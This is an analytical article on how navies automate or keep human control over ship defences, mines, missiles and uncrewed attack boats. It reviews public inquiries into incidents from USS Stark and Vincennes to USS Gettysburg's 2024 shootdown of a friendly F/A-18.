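Montgomery thinks waiting for a human order is becoming dangerous. She opens with an imaginary attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer's launcher is disabled and the alarm sounds less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit, too late for the crew's response to take effect. In her view, policy-makers overestimate how much time modern missiles leave officers to decide and how good their judgement is under pressure.

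The first half of that argument is strong, since a supersonic missile leaves around 13 seconds for a decision even in favourable conditions. The second half is harder to accept, because the operators' distrust was partly justified. If a crew doesn't know how its own statements will combine, a human operator is the only part of the system that might notice a strange result. Montgomery herself says the machine must be predictable and transparent to be trusted. Until a navy meets those conditions, it has reason to enable automatic fire only in a narrow sector and for a short time, when it expects an attack.

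Montgomery found that American crews leave far less to the software than official publicity suggests. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, praises Aegis for automation that "minimizes operator dependency" and allows nearly instant decisions to engage. That describes what the system was built to do rather than how crews normally use it.

### Close-in guns and their foreign counterparts

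Ships without Aegis can also have automated defences. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (Norcutt, 2001) describes a combat system that connects existing radars and weapons on such ships, and reports that it was already working on 11 American landing ships.

A close-in weapon system can be more independent still, because one mount may hold the radar, the computer and the gun. The best known is the American Phalanx, which the US Navy and the manufacturer, Raytheon, describe as able to search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and assess the result by itself. Its tests are simpler than those in an Aegis statement, and include whether the target is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether its path could take it into the ship.

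In its automatic anti-air mode, Phalanx fires when a track passes these tests, and the operator can order it to hold fire. In its manual anti-air mode, the display recommends firing and the operator has to press a button. Newer versions add a camera so the operator can pick out small boats and slow aircraft.

The incoming missile from the earlier example would meet Phalanx's criteria for firing, but the airliner wouldn't, because it stays far out of range. Phalanx doesn't send its own IFF challenge, so a working transponder wouldn't protect a friendly jet, and the jet with the broken transponder would be no worse off than any other. A course that clearly misses the ship would protect the jet, as would a sailor who switches the gun out of automatic before the jet returns.

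European makers offer similar weapons. Thales describes the Dutch Goalkeeper, a 30 mm gun, as automatic from searching for targets to destroying them and choosing the next one. This is the maker's claim about what the gun can do, and it doesn't show what orders govern its use on a Dutch frigate.

Russian exporters advertise automatic operation for Kashtan, which combines guns and short-range missiles, and for its successor, Pantsir-M. There is less public evidence about Chinese guns. Chinese media praise the 11-barrel Type 1130 for firing more than 10,000 rounds a minute. It is designed for the last few seconds of an attack, so it probably has an automatic mode, but this is an inference from its purpose. Sales claims about successful interceptions also call for caution.

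Israel has fitted some of its Sa'ar 5 corvettes with Phalanx, whose automatic mode is well described, alongside its own Barak missiles.

### Torpedoes and mines that find their own targets

A crew often can't stop a homing torpedo or missile after launch, so human control depends more on the limits people set beforehand. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. People have longer to think when they decide in advance, but they know less about what will be there when the weapon arrives.

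Homing torpedoes have steered themselves toward targets since May 1943, when the American Mk-24 "Fido" was first used in combat. An aircraft dropped it near a German submarine, and it followed the sounds that its underwater microphones picked up. A modern torpedo may run a set distance before searching with sonar. The crew can limit the search with settings such as a minimum depth, which keeps an anti-submarine torpedo away from surface ships.

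van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a guided torpedo doesn't make a moral decision when it hits, because people made that decision at launch. They are less sure about a mine programmed to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain ship. The target is then a description, and the mine's software has to judge whether something fits it. They conclude that nobody can draw the boundary exactly and that experts must judge how much freedom the software has to interpret its orders.

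The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, combined the two weapons. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains how it operated. Sailors or aircrew placed a capsule containing a torpedo in deep water, where it was anchored to the seabed. The mine's sonar filtered out surface ships. When the mine classified a contact as a hostile submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the target without further human action.

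Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, thinks the risk of a wrong engagement was extremely low. He reasons that there were no civilian objects deep underwater, the mine responded to a particular kind of acoustic signature, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. This reasoning is persuasive for merchant ships but less so for neutral submarines. India, for example, had bought submarines from the Soviet Union, and a mine set to detect Soviet machinery might not have distinguished an Indian submarine from a Soviet one. The safeguard for neutral submarines would have been the choice of where to lay the mines.

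Hammerhead is a US Navy project for a newer mine of the same type, meant to hold a lightweight torpedo. An uncrewed underwater vehicle could lay it. If the vehicle travels without a communications link, the last person to make a decision may be the one who programs its mission before it leaves port. The outcome would then depend on whether the vehicle reached the right place and the mine recognised the right sounds, perhaps weeks later.

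### Missiles that search an area

When an anti-ship missile is fired over the horizon, its target keeps moving while it flies. The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which came into service in the early 1980s, flew towards the target's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch, according to Work.

The size of that area follows from the target's speed and the length of the flight:

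search area = π × (target speed × flight time)²

If a missile flies for half an hour and its target can make 30 knots, the target could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles (about 28 km) of its last known position, a circle of roughly 2,400 km². With one ship for every 200 km², the circle would hold about 12 ships. Halving the flight time would cut the area to a quarter and the number of ships to about three. An officer can therefore considerably reduce the risk of engaging the wrong ship by firing from closer in or getting a newer position, but both may expose the officer's own side to attack.

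Work classifies this Tomahawk as an autonomous weapon that searches within bounds. The label is debatable because an officer chose the target ship before launch, but the missile could not confirm that the ship it found was the same one. The United States never used the missile in combat and has since retired it.

Newer missiles have better ways to tell ships apart. Kongsberg says its Naval Strike Missile recognises its target from an infrared image, and Lockheed Martin says its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can pick out a particular ship in a group. If these claims hold in combat, the missiles should hit fewer merchant ships than the old Tomahawk would have. But a navy might use that accuracy to fire from farther away with poorer information, which would cancel some of the benefit.

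The American military has rejected at least one such weapon because of the risk of unintended engagements. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an air-launched weapon for hunting missile launchers on land, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk was too high, especially over a large area or a long search. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to jam. Work presents the decision as proof of American caution. This is only one case, and Work helped run the Defense Department, but cancelling a weapon that had passed its tests is stronger evidence of caution than publishing a principle.

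### What a mode proves

An automatic mode gives a navy the option of firing without an order for each shot, but its presence doesn't show whether, or how often, crews use it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy partly reflects this difference. It classes a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, even if its crew always uses the semi-autonomous mode, but exempts supervised self-defence from the senior review.

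The best comparison for the US Navy's Aegis is a land system, the US Army's Patriot. In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered whether one system could serve both services, decided against it, and ended up with these two. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute. The two systems find and engage targets in much the same way. Yet Montgomery reports that in Iraq in 2003 the army let fairly junior crews supervise Patriot while it fired automatically, whereas the navy required a person to approve each Aegis engagement.

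She attributes this to their missions. A Patriot battery defended a known place against a narrow range of threats, while an Aegis ship had to watch in every direction and could start an international crisis with one mistaken shot. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, commanders told the crews to stop using the fully automatic modes. The army kept the same launchers and radars but accepted a greater risk of missing an attacker.

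The United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and Israel all have Phalanx at sea, but their published policies on human control range from a detailed directive to almost nothing. The five countries differ in who may switch the gun to automatic, in which waters, after what warning and for how long, so having the same weapon does not mean they accept the same risk.

Navies pay for automatic modes because they expect to need them, and a captain who sees incoming missiles can switch one on within moments, whatever his usual practice. A navy that has such a mode has accepted that it may one day use it. Training also matters, because a crew that has always approved each shot by hand may have little experience supervising the software when it has to.

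For some weapons, the design also fixes how much human control remains after launch. A captain cannot recall a mine that has no receiver, and a person on watch cannot control a missile that has flown out of contact, whatever the navy's policy. The navy's choice is whether to buy such weapons and where to use them. With a ship's own guns and interceptors, the crew can adjust the level of human control each time it changes the mode.

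## What inquiries into wrong and missed shots found

Navies keep their weapon settings secret, but investigators sometimes publish them after a ship fires at the wrong target or fails to fire at the right one. Their reports are the best public evidence of how crews use automatic and manual modes under pressure. In the two most famous cases, a ship's failure to fire in 1987 influenced the captain who fired at the wrong target in 1988.

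### USS Stark: defences that nobody switched on

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors, and Stark never fired a weapon. Iraq called the attack a mistake.

The ship had plenty of warning. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a radar plane reported the Mirage at 20:00, and the frigate's own radar found it at 20:58, about 70 miles away. At 21:02 the fighter's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, for permission to send a standard radio warning, and Moncrief told him to wait. The Mirage turned towards the ship at 21:05, but the watch didn't notice the turn for two minutes. By then the pilot was launching his first missile, which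 hit at 21:09.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry. A heavily redacted copy of its report (U.S. Navy, 2018) shows that the crew was unready. The Phalanx gun was on standby, and the technician who operated it had left on personal business. The weapons control officer's position was empty. Sailors armed the launchers for chaff (clouds of metal strips that mislead a missile's radar) only seconds before the first hit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the operator of the radar-warning set had also turned off its missile alarm because it sounded too easily and distracted him.

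The captain, Glenn Brindel, said his crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He accepted a greater risk of failing to stop an attack to avoid shooting at the wrong aircraft. He had some reason to, since Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship.

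But a crew can leave a gun in manual and still be ready to switch it to automatic. Three days before the attack on Stark, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. Her crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that her weapons could aim at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship. These steps put the Mirage at almost no risk, and they would have saved time that Stark's crew lacked.

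Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel disagreed, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* gave him some support, saying that Phalanx should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. The missiles also approached from near the edge of the gun's arc, so automatic mode might not have saved the ship.

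Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. The commander of the Atlantic Fleet reprimanded them instead, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported. Moncrief resigned. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which officials expected to cost him more than $100,000 in retirement pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*.

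### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

After the Stark attack, American commanders in the Gulf received new rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and had crossed into Iranian waters when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes after the ship's radar detected the airliner, the crew shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

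Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered and found that they differed on nearly every important point.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | An ordinary code that any aircraft can send | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
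| Height | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet at the firing order | Descending, with several men recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and increasing |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering off into an attack position |

The mistaken identification of an F-14 came from a receiver set to the wrong place. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his screen as it left the airport, but the area from which the receiver picked up signals did not move with the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he may well have picked up a military aircraft parked on the ground. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and his colleagues repeated it.

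The mistake about height is harder to explain. In the last half minute, a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show height. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct figure on his console but didn't look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people unconsciously distort new evidence to fit what they already believe. The airliner had climbed through 7,800 feet well before the shot, and fell back through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

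People controlled every stage of this engagement. Only the captain, Will Rogers, and his tactical action officer could release weapons. Rogers asked the task force commander for permission to fire. The commander agreed after telling the ship to warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data to check the ship's reports. Rogers then waited until the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away, half the distance at which he had first proposed to shoot. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with its fire on hold, and the other was out of order.

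Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. No other public inquiry has come so close to blaming a mistaken shot on how people handled accurate data. An automatic mode might still have fired on the airliner. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and local orders labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A rule to fire on anything that flew straight at the ship without a friendly IFF reply could also have matched Flight 655.

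Some people read the aircraft correctly. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, the captain judged that it was no threat because of its course, its lack of military radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and what he had seen before. Two of his men thought it was an Iranian pilgrim flight. They said they had told their tactical action officer, who didn't remember being told. Aboard Vincennes, an officer jumped up and suggested that it was a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

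The Pentagon's early public account contained the same mistakes as the crew's reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at first that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph, and outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

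Nobody lost rank or command. Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it let an airliner fly into a gun battle. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the regional commander to withdraw the one administrative censure the commander had issued, according to a covering memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command.

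### USS Jarrett and Yuugiri: guns that chose the wrong object

Phalanx has also fired at the wrong target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at a group of allied ships off Kuwait, and the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff to protect itself. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit Missouri without seriously hurting anyone. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the remaining missile.

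During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Its rounds struck USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The gun seems to have worked as its makers intended, because the checks it runs before firing do not cover which ships lie behind an object. No punishment is on public record, and much of what the public knows about the incident comes from a Pentagon study of depleted uranium, which the ammunition contained, rather than from an inquiry into the decision to use automatic mode.

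On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri's Phalanx gun, which hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the aircraft was clear of the area in which the gun could engage, although people often cite the incident as another case of a gun out of control. The officer decided when to fire, but the gun's automatic targeting determined whether it hit the aircraft or the target. A human in the loop prevents this kind of error only if the order restricts the weapon to one particular object. Any discipline that followed is not widely known outside Japan.

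### INS Hanit: the same choice as Stark

On 14 July 2006, nineteen years after the attack on Stark, Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit with an anti-ship missile of Chinese design, killing four sailors. The ship was blockading Lebanon at the time. Its crew had made a similar choice to Stark's and left the automatic defences inactive, although the ship carried both the Phalanx gun system and Barak missiles.

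Press accounts give two reasons. The crew did not believe that Hezbollah had such a missile, although naval intelligence had received hints that it might. Israeli aircraft were also flying nearby, and an automatic system might have fired at them. Accounts differ on whether the crew deliberately switched everything off or a technical fault also contributed, and Israel has not published the full inquiry. Israeli newspapers reported that the navy reprimanded several officers.

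If the crew believed there was no missile, leaving the defences off was a sensible way to protect friendly pilots. The most damaging error was therefore probably the intelligence assessment ashore, which an investigator would miss by looking only at the ship's switches.

### Two European frigates in the Red Sea

The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and European frigates joined the defence. On 26 February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an unidentified drone, which turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. According to German press reports, the drone was not sending an IFF reply, and the crew had asked allied forces whose it was but had not found out. Both missiles fell into the sea, reportedly because of a technical fault. The defence ministry confirmed that the ship had fired on a drone that was not hostile, but did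 not publish an inquiry or announce any discipline.

This was a wrong engagement even though the drone survived. The Germans had time to ask questions and were right to ask them, but this failed because the drone was apparently flying for a separate American mission that the allies had not properly coordinated with the European one. Giving the crew more time or requiring another officer to approve the shot would not have fixed that. The next day Hessen shot down two Houthi drones.

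During a drone attack on 9 March 2024, a fault in the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt's radar and combat management system stopped her from launching missiles for about half an hour. She used her guns, but around half of the shells exploded too early, some close to the ship. She still shot down four drones.

The public learned of the failure because a Danish defence news site published a message from the frigate's captain, who complained that the authorities had known about the problem for years without treating it as urgent. On 3 April the defence minister dismissed General Flemming Lentfer, the chief of defence, for not telling him about the fault. Lentfer is the most senior officer to lose his post in any of these incidents. No one is known to have been punished for the fault itself.

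### USS Gettysburg: the weeks before

The Navy's 152-page report on USS Gettysburg, released in December 2025, is the fullest recent account of a wrong engagement. The cruiser directed air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. She rejoined the group on 18 December 2024, three days before she shot down the F/A-18. A strike group officer told investigators that their joint training had lasted two days and left no time to try again when something did not work.

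The ship's equipment was also failing. The IFF display sometimes showed old replies, left out the encrypted military ones, or failed to match a reply to the track the ships were sharing. Link 16, the data network through which ships and jets exchange positions, dropped out repeatedly. On the night of the incident, it was down from about six in the evening until just after nine, Air Force Times reports. Reports of these faults did not properly reach the chain of command or the sailors on watch.

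IFF and Link 16 were both unreliable in the same weeks, although two independent systems should rarely fail together. The watch believed both were working, and an aircraft that shows no friendly reply looks far more suspicious to someone who thinks the equipment is working.

### The night of the shooting

The carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets on the evening of 21 December, and the Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned jets from the strike to hunt drones and missiles. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

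As the jets returned, some radio messages went unanswered, and the watch on the cruiser Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship was recovering her own helicopter, which reduced her radar coverage until shortly before she fired. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. The crew had therefore lost most of the ways it might have recognised the two Super Hornets approaching the carrier, and mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

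Gettysburg fired twice between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time on 21 December, which was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet lit his afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. He saw the missile's motor burn out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. The Washington Times reports that this missile deactivated before impact, but public accounts do not establish whether anyone aboard the cruiser played a part in deactivating it. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

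The lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice something wrong. He saw the symbols for friendly aircraft appear on what the screen had shown as an enemy missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the staff's battle watch captain gave no order to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

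Command by negation depends on a commander who knows enough to object and does so in time. An interceptor reaches a returning jet 20 km away in about 17 seconds. So by the time anyone on the staff understood the situation, a veto could have protected only the aircraft that the cruiser hadn't yet fired at.

### What the Navy found, and what it kept back

The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They said action at several levels could have prevented his decision to fire, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* both quote that phrase, but The War Zone prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The public accounts do not give the Aegis mode, but they consistently describe the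 shot as the captain's decision.

Rogers and the Gettysburg's captain both had little time and mistaken teams, but the investigators judged them by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted sensibly on what his crew told him, and called his decision prudent. The Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against "the totality of information available", and held that he could have understood and reduced the faults in his equipment and the weaknesses in his crew. By that standard Rogers would have been judged more harshly, because a console beside him showed the airliner's true altitude.

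Official accounts differ on how much to blame the machines. The War Zone reports that one officer told reporters the IFF problem affected ships well beyond the cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion, but does not mention equipment problems.

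The Navy has not disclosed who was punished or how. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The Washington Times adds that he had finished a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't say whether he lost the command for cause. A senior officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved" and said he felt no obligation to publish them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, he said the actions could range from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law.

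The same Navy release states that Truman's captain lost his command after a collision with a merchant ship, so general privacy rules do not explain the silence. Aircrew shared their accounts with squadron mates, and a third party posted them on social media. The investigators said these disclosures happened because the aircrew were upset at an apparent lack of accountability and of action to prevent a repeat. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had accumulated.

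### Routine engagements in the Red Sea

Most shots in the Red Sea hit their intended targets. In January 2025 the Navy disclosed that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 other interceptors and 160 five-inch shells since October 2023, or about 380 rounds in all. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times over roughly the same period and did not hit any American warships.

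Two of the 380 shots, or about 0.5 per cent, are known to have gone towards friendly aircraft. As a share of the 220 missiles fired, that is 0.9 per cent. The true rate of wrong engagements may be higher, since ships often fire more than once at a target and other mistakes may be secret. The count excludes German and other allied shots.

Crews had very different amounts of time to decide. On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over about 10 hours. When a drone flying at 50 m/s appears on the radar horizon 24.7 km away, a crew has more than seven minutes to decide. The same calculation gives 13 seconds for a supersonic missile. American officers estimated that the captain had 9 to 15 seconds against a ballistic missile. The British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down seven drones in one night in January 2024, and public accounts of that fight also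 describe the crew operating the defences rather than the ship firing automatically.

This record weakens but doesn't refute the argument that a ship cannot survive if a person must order each shot. The Houthis never sent a large salvo of supersonic sea-skimming missiles, which is the attack that advocates of automatic fire have in mind. The Navy also hasn't said publicly which mode Phalanx was in when a destroyer used it against a cruise missile a mile away.

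### Does a human order prevent wrong engagements?

Keeping a person in the loop does not prevent all wrong engagements. People ordered the shots from Vincennes, Yuugiri and Gettysburg, and apparently those from Hessen. Of the wrong engagements above, only those by Jarrett and El Paso came from a gun firing by itself. But crews keep a person in the loop nearly all the time, so most errors would happen that way even if people were better at the job than software. A list like this therefore doesn't prove that people are the weak point, as supporters of automation sometimes claim. A fair comparison needs the number of errors per engagement in each mode, which no navy publishes.

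The list also leaves out the times people held fire. The captain of Sides looked at Flight 655 and decided not to fire. Someone on Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet, though no one has publicly explained why. Crews in the Gulf in the 1980s and the Red Sea in the 2020s watched thousands of airliners, friendly jets and false radar echoes without firing. Nobody opens an inquiry into those decisions. Many of them were easy, and software with sensible limits would also have made them correctly, so they can't all count in favour of human control.

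A human check is most useful when it draws on separate evidence. The captain of Sides had his own radar picture and wasn't in a gun battle. The task force commander who approved the Vincennes shot knew only what Vincennes had told him, so his approval added no information. The officers on Gettysburg shared a mistaken belief about their equipment. A policy that counts approvals would treat all of these as human control.

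Punishment may affect how much risk a captain accepts. Brindel lost his career after he held fire and 37 of his sailors died, while Rogers kept his after he fired and killed 290 foreign civilians. Rogers was already thinking about Stark on the day, since Fogarty listed that attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. An American captain who compared the two outcomes in 1988 could reasonably conclude that shooting was safer for him. The Gettysburg report weakens that conclusion, but the victims in that case were American airmen, and other captains cannot learn much from the penalties because they are secret.

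### What inquiries leave out

Investigators work backwards from a known failure, so every warning sign looks clearer to them than it did to the crew. They also interview people who remember events poorly and have reason to protect themselves. Tapes from the Aegis system aboard Vincennes showed that crew members had misremembered events, but investigators could not recover what the captain and his air-defence adviser had called up on their own displays.

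Secrecy hides much of the evidence of how much risk a navy tolerates. The Stark report blacks out long passages on weapons and readiness. The Fogarty report includes some of the cruiser's automatic alert rules and hides others, and the Gettysburg report omits names, penalties and many of its conclusions. Still, the United States publishes more than most countries. Germany, Israel and Japan have released far less about their cases, and China and Russia have no comparable public inquiries into machine-speed decisions at sea. The list of American errors is therefore long partly because the United States discloses more and has had many ships in combat.

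Most of the incidents have more than one cause. In the table, "wrong setting" includes equipment that a crew left switched off or pointed at the wrong place. The entries for Hanit and Hessen are based on press reports.

| Incident | Did a person order the shot? | Machine fault | Human misreading | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | No shot | Disputed | The watch assumed that the jet would fly past | Phalanx on standby, missile alarm off |
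| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | None found, though the large screens lacked height | A climbing airliner became a diving F-14 | IFF receiver listening at the airport |
| Jarrett, 1991 | No | None known | None known | Automatic fire with a friendly ship close by |
| Yuugiri, 1996 | Yes | The gun tracked the aircraft instead of the target | The officer gave the order too early | None known |
| Hanit, 2006 | No shot | Accounts differ | The crew thought there was no missile threat | Automatic defences inactive |
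| Hessen, 2024 | Apparently | None known before the shot | An allied drone looked hostile | Not public |
| Iver Huitfeldt, 2024 | Yes, with guns | Radar, combat system and shells | None known | None known |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | IFF and Link 16 | Returning jets looked like cruise missiles | Not public |

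## Who controlled armed uncrewed vessels in combat

In nearly all the incidents that navies have investigated, the people who decided whether to fire were aboard the ship. The operator of an uncrewed attack boat may sit at a console hundreds of kilometres away and see only what the boat's cameras send back. Human control then depends on a communications link, which an enemy will try to break.

### What the operator needs from the link

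To steer a boat into a target, the operator needs to receive live video and send commands. Direct radio has a limited range over water because the Earth's curve blocks it, much as it hides a low missile from radar. By the radar horizon formula, an antenna on a 100 m cliff can reach a boat with a 1 m antenna up to about 45 km away. Ukraine's boats go much farther than that, so they use satellites. The basic Magura attack boat has thermal cameras and several satellite channels, according to Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, cited in *Magura drone carriers struck Russian radar assets in occupied Crimea* (Levytska, 2026).

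Satellite links can fail without enemy interference. In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen US Navy boats bobbing off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. Attacks by groups of boats could face the same problem, since each boat sends its own video.

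If the link holds and the video is clear, the operator usually has enough time to look at the target again and turn the boat away. A boat travelling at 35 knots (18 m/s) takes almost three minutes to cover its last 3 km, far longer than a ship's crew has to respond to a supersonic missile.

### What a boat can do when the link fails

Someone has to decide before departure what the boat will do if it loses contact. Forces keep these settings secret, but there are five basic options.

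| Programmed response | What human control remains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | None until the link returns, and then full control | The boat drifts into something, or the enemy captures it |
| Return to a set place | A person chose the route but can't change it | Jammed satellite navigation sends an armed boat off course |
| Scuttle or self-destruct | A person decided beforehand to give up the boat | The explosion hurts someone nearby |
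| Continue to a fixed point and explode | A person chose the place but can't see what is there now | Another vessel has moved into the way |
| Attack a target already chosen | A person chose the object but can't call off the attack | The software starts following a different object |

An armed boat left adrift endangers passing ships much as a drifting mine does, even though stopping seems cautious. Other vessels can also collide with a stopped boat. In a July 2025 test off California, one American drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. A software fault caused the accident.

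Continuing to a fixed point after losing the control link works against a pier but poorly against a moving ship. If a boat travelling at 18 m/s loses its link 2 km from the target, it needs about 111 seconds to arrive. A ship making 15 knots will move roughly 860 m in that time, so the boat will probably explode in empty water or beside whatever has taken the ship's place.

Attacking a chosen target requires automatic terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a ship in the video and software follows its image and steers the boat for the last stretch. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), writing about drones in general, lists terminal guidance and target locking among the tasks that machine learning can handle, but says such drones still need general guidance from an operator. Under the American directive, a boat guided this way is semi-autonomous, while one that looks for a new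 target after losing its link is autonomous, though a witness on shore couldn't tell which kind had hit a ship.

The setting also reflects how much risk a force accepts. Boats that carry on will hit more real targets than boats that stop or scuttle themselves, but they will occasionally hit something that is not a target.

### How Ukraine's boats are piloted

Ukraine has by far the longest combat record with uncrewed attack boats, but its navy operates neither of the two best-known types. Group 13, a unit of Defence Intelligence, operates the Magura family, and the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) operates the Sea Baby.

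People steer both the Magura and the Sea Baby by remote control. *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (The Independent, 2025) carries a report by Associated Press journalists who saw Maguras at a demonstration in December 2025. Operators control the boats from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency that drew on AP's reporting, also describes the Sea Baby as remotely piloted.

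The commander of Group 13, who uses the call sign 13th, described some of the operators' decisions in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). On the February 2024 night when his unit sank the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov, it had set out after a different target, but the operators redirected the boats when new intelligence showed the ship heading towards them. He also said that if barges block the way into a port, an operator can order the leading boat to explode and clear a path for the rest. In these accounts, a person controls both the choice of target and the detonation. The accounts come from one side's commander, who didn't say what the boats do when jamming cuts them off, only that his unit develops countermeasures and equips boats for the threats around each target.

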